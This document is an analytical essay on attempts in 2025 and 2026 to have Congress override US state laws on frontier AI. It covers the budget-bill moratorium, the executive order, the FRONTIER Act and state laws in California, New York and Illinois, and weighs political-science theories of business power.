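How much power the states lose depends on how the federal override is worded. New York's RAISE Act gives AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If Congress set a limit of 7 days and barred states from setting stricter ones (a ceiling), New York could no longer require reports within 72 hours. If Congress allowed stricter limits (a floor), New York's rule would survive and only California's would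 give way. A moratorium stops the states from acting without necessarily setting any federal rule.

Supporters of preemption mostly make arguments about cost. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, warned that a patchwork of state laws would crush start-ups, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

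### From the budget bill to the FRONTIER Act

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Clause in the annual defence bill | Override, wording not public | Left out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money | In force |
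| March 2026 | White House framework | Asked Congress to override burdensome laws | No statute |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | No laws on developing AI models for three years | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treats conflicting laws as already overridden | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties for AI developers in three areas | In committee, being rewritten |

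The House put the moratorium into Trump's budget bill in May 2025. Such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass one without Democratic votes. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in June that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it and would otherwise have voted no.

Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the moratorium a condition for receiving certain federal broadband grants. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that spared some state laws, then changed her mind. She said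 the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

The vote of 99 to 1 overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, and once he had given up, his allies had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. The 47 Democrats and independents needed only four Republicans to win, and two Republicans, Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, sponsored the amendment. The budget bill then passed 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. One more Republican defection would have defeated it, so party leaders had good reason not to risk the bill for a clause about AI.

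Cruz called the idea "not at all dead" that September, according to Whitford (2025), in *State AI law moratorium proposal 'not at all dead'*. In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump backed the idea on social media the next day, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed it. Outsiders never learned the exact wording, and The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, warned that the measure might wipe out state laws protecting children. The idea had little support in Congress, partly because there was no national standard to replace the state laws, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry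 Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Trump signed his executive order nine days later. In March 2026 the White House followed it with a framework for legislation and asked Congress to pass a law by the end of the year. Blackburn released her own 291-page draft at about the same time, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026), so Republicans still had rival plans.

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first version of the request backed by a Democrat. For three years, states could regulate how people used AI but not how companies built it. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following those plans, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.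 These federal duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but thought its preemption clause would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good. The clause covered state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody could be sure which laws it would override. Bullock, who studies AI law and favours regulation, predicted that most AI safety advocates would stop opposing the bill if it overrode only the state rules it replaced with federal ones.

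Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was much closer to that. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their laws protecting children, their general laws and their rules for businesses that use AI. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had criticised the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal yet and welcomed its narrower preemption.

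On 19 November, just over two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a further rewrite of the bill that had come closest to a single national standard. The rewrite would make the federal rules a minimum and keep state laws that protect people more, so the bill would no longer create a single standard.

### What pollsters asked about preemption

Voters have had little say in this, and polls are a poor substitute because answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes preemption. Opponents of the June draft circulated polls from the two sponsors' districts, which Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported. In Obernolte's district, 56% opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk". In Trahan's, 63% gave a similar answer.

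The word "weaken" slants the question, because the two sides disagreed about whether the draft would do that. The draft would have replaced California's rules with federal ones, including audits that California doesn't require. Given the slant, 56% is rather low, since far larger majorities support almost any safety measure when a pollster mentions no drawback. The result also doesn't conflict with Annenberg's finding that more people want the federal government than the states to lead on AI, since federal minimum standards that states could exceed would satisfy both preferences.

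A better poll would randomly split its sample into three groups and ask each about a different national law: one stricter than their state's, one about as strict, or one weaker. It would then ask whether that law should replace the state's. If support was much lower only for the weaker law, people would be objecting to lost protection more than to preemption. Telling half of each group that a named company supports the law would show whether distrust made any difference.

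### The state laws that passed

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster. State Senator Scott Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports that summer, after a panel of experts advising the governor recommended more transparency. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits in September, shortly before the final vote.

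Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had opposed it, but once it became law, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path towards harmonising its rules with the federal government's, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). The letter also lists Meta among the companies that accepted the law's direction. Accepting it took fairly little effort. Bullock notes that Musk's xAI complies with a bare-bones document that describes its safety practices only in general terms.

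New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. The RAISE Act would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Some technology companies and investors campaigned against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The changes removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and made much of the law resemble California's. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke well of this version, but Leading the Future still spent heavily against Alex Bores, who helped write the law.

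The Illinois legislature had passed its own bill, SB 315, by early June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois thus enacted a requirement that California legislators had dropped less than a year earlier. Bullock doubts that the requirement will work well, because developers will choose and pay their auditors and no state agency has clear power to write detailed rules for them.

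The companies didn't stop these laws, but the California and New York laws both lost provisions that would have cost the companies more. Distrust of AI executives may help explain why legislators wanted to pass laws, but legislators still softened the details.

### What three theories of business power predict

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention, because politicians and journalists deferred to managers' expertise on a technical subject. When voters did pay attention, politicians could gain by opposing managers, and managers' expertise gave them less influence.

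If Culpepper is right, preemption should have the best chance of passing as an obscure clause in a long bill, and companies should have more influence over the details of a law than over whether it passes. Much of the record fits this. The moratorium passed the House while members such as Greene hadn't noticed it, then failed in the Senate after six weeks of publicity. Companies failed to prevent a New York law but gained a good deal in the negotiations over its text.

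However, mainly governors, attorneys general and campaign groups noticed the moratorium, rather than ordinary voters. Even in the 2026 campaign, AI was rarely the main issue, according to Athena Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). The federal drafting doesn't fit Culpepper's prediction well either. Between June and November 2026, lawyers and campaigners pored over a highly technical clause, and it became less favourable to companies such as OpenAI and Google at each stage. Low public attention helps business only if its opponents have no experts of their own, and by 2026 opponents of preemption had plenty.

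Another political scientist, Mark Smith, examined issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took positions between 1953 and 1996. He reported in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) that issues that unite businesses tend to be ones that voters notice and the parties disagree about. Elected officials follow public opinion on these issues, so united business wins mainly when the public already agrees with it. Lobbying can have more influence on narrower issues that divide companies.

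In 2025 most of the technology industry's lobbying groups favoured preemption, and most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, so Mark Smith's finding predicts the defeat. It also predicts that a united business lobby will produce a fight between Republicans and Democrats, but Republicans fought each other too. Anthropic opposed preemption, so the industry wasn't fully united, but one company's dissent seems too little to explain so many Republican defections. Under this theory, the outcome depends on whether voters like the policy, and their opinion of Altman or Zuckerberg matters only if it affects that.

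In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued that millions of satisfied users give companies like Amazon and Uber a kind of power that older industries lacked, because these users will resist a law that threatens a service they rely on. This support weakens when a scandal or a campaign leads people to think as citizens instead of as customers.

ChatGPT has many users, but they would hardly notice a state law on safety plans, so the theory predicts that they won't defend OpenAI against one. In the preemption fight, they played nothing like the part that Uber's passengers played in California in 2020. Blackburn's remark about "kids, creators, and conservatives" also invited people to think as parents and citizens.

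A harder test came on 12 June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He describes a debate about the motives of officials and Anthropic's executives, as well as calls for a proper law. He doesn't mention a revolt by users, but he wasn't looking for one, and people who lost Fable could switch to another chatbot.

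Culpepper's theory fits best overall, if we count attention from organised opponents as well as from voters. None of the three theories depends on the public distrusting executives personally.

### Other explanations for the defeats

State officials had their own reason to object to the moratorium: it would have taken power from them. S&P Global (2025) reported that the National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislators of both parties, opposes any attempt to override state AI laws by statute or executive action. Its members would probably have resisted a similar request from an industry everyone admired. But concern for states' rights is rarely enough to stop Congress from overriding state law, as it has on air fares and employee benefit plans.

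Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their states had valuable AI rules and disliked putting popular broadband grants at risk. Tennessee, Blackburn's state, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Linking the moratorium to broadband money solved Cruz's problem with Senate rules but gave rural states another reason to oppose him.

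Child safety is harder to separate from distrust. Blackburn objected that technology companies would exploit children if states couldn't stop them, which shows distrust of the companies as well as concern for children. After the clause was left out of the defence bill, Senator Josh Hawley told Fox News that Congress could start on a national standard by banning chatbots for minors. But child safety can't be the only obstacle, because the FRONTIER Act leaves state child-protection laws alone and still hasn't passed.

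Splits among the companies probably mattered more in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025, senators could cite Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, but they could already cite 17 Republican governors who opposed it. Since then, super PACs funded by rival AI interests have backed different national rules, and Anthropic has drafted its own preemption bill, so a legislator can no longer satisfy the whole industry by voting for one proposal.

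Comparing the attempts helps to sort out these explanations. No Democratic senator voted to keep the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules in return. The June 2026 draft did offer some, and one Democrat put her name to it. Three sponsored the narrower bill in July. Nothing suggests that Americans came to trust AI executives more during that year, but the content of the proposals changed, and so did the perceived danger of the technology. Bullock reports that Trahan decided to support the June draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April.

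Distrust therefore can't explain why some versions of preemption attracted more support than others. It may partly explain what legislators wanted in return for overriding state laws. If they had trusted AI executives more, they might have accepted weaker federal duties, but nobody has tested that.

### Where the request went next

After the votes failed, the White House tried to discourage state laws without new legislation. In his December 2025 order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws.

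The money was the part of a $42 billion programme that states would not need for building networks. One consultant's blog, POTs and PANs' *New BEAD*, put it at about $21 billion. According to Lawfare, the administration's theory was that the law behind the programme lets officials consider a state's AI policy when they judge whether its spending plans serve the public interest. But the Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list and still hadn't published it in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The order evidently didn't deter states, which were regulating AI more and more six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that spring, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

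Challenging state laws in court was more promising. On 9 April, xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, which was the only state law Trump had singled out in his order. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said the law required companies to prevent their systems from unintentionally affecting racial groups or the sexes differently, but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

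No judge had ruled on these claims when Colorado replaced the law on 14 May with one based mainly on giving people notice. The new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but Colorado legislators were already trying to amend the law when xAI sued, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

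Lawsuits are a slower way to block state AI laws than a federal statute. The Washington Legal Foundation, which favours preemption by Congress, points out that each suit can challenge only one law and that the plaintiff must prove it unconstitutional. States passed 145 AI laws in 2025 alone, according to figures cited by S&P Global.

Federal agencies could in theory override more state laws. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, had already objected to similar efforts at the Federal Communications Commission.

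Public distrust has little direct effect in these places, because federal judges serve for life, agency commissioners are appointed, and Trump can't run for president again. It can still have an indirect effect. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and an attorney general who defends a state law against Musk's company may expect to benefit politically. The companies' opponents also don't need the public to follow a case as long as groups like EPIC follow it.

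Preemption also appears in bills that few people outside an industry follow. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two examples, both still at an early stage in August. One targets unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness and would override most newer state laws on the subject. The other covers imitations of artists' styles and would override some claims under state law. Because the bills would give people new rights, voters might not object to the preemption even if they noticed it.

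The wording of the FRONTIER Act now matters more to the companies than any of this. In the July text, the ban on "new" state duties could cover only duties adopted after the bill becomes law, which would spare SB 53, although Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53. In the November version, somebody will have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one, which could be difficult if a state demanded faster incident reports but weaker audits. Company lawyers will have detailed opinions on such questions, which few voters will ever consider.

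The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control. If the new version still sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, OpenAI and Google could face new federal duties on top of the stricter state rules they had hoped to remove.
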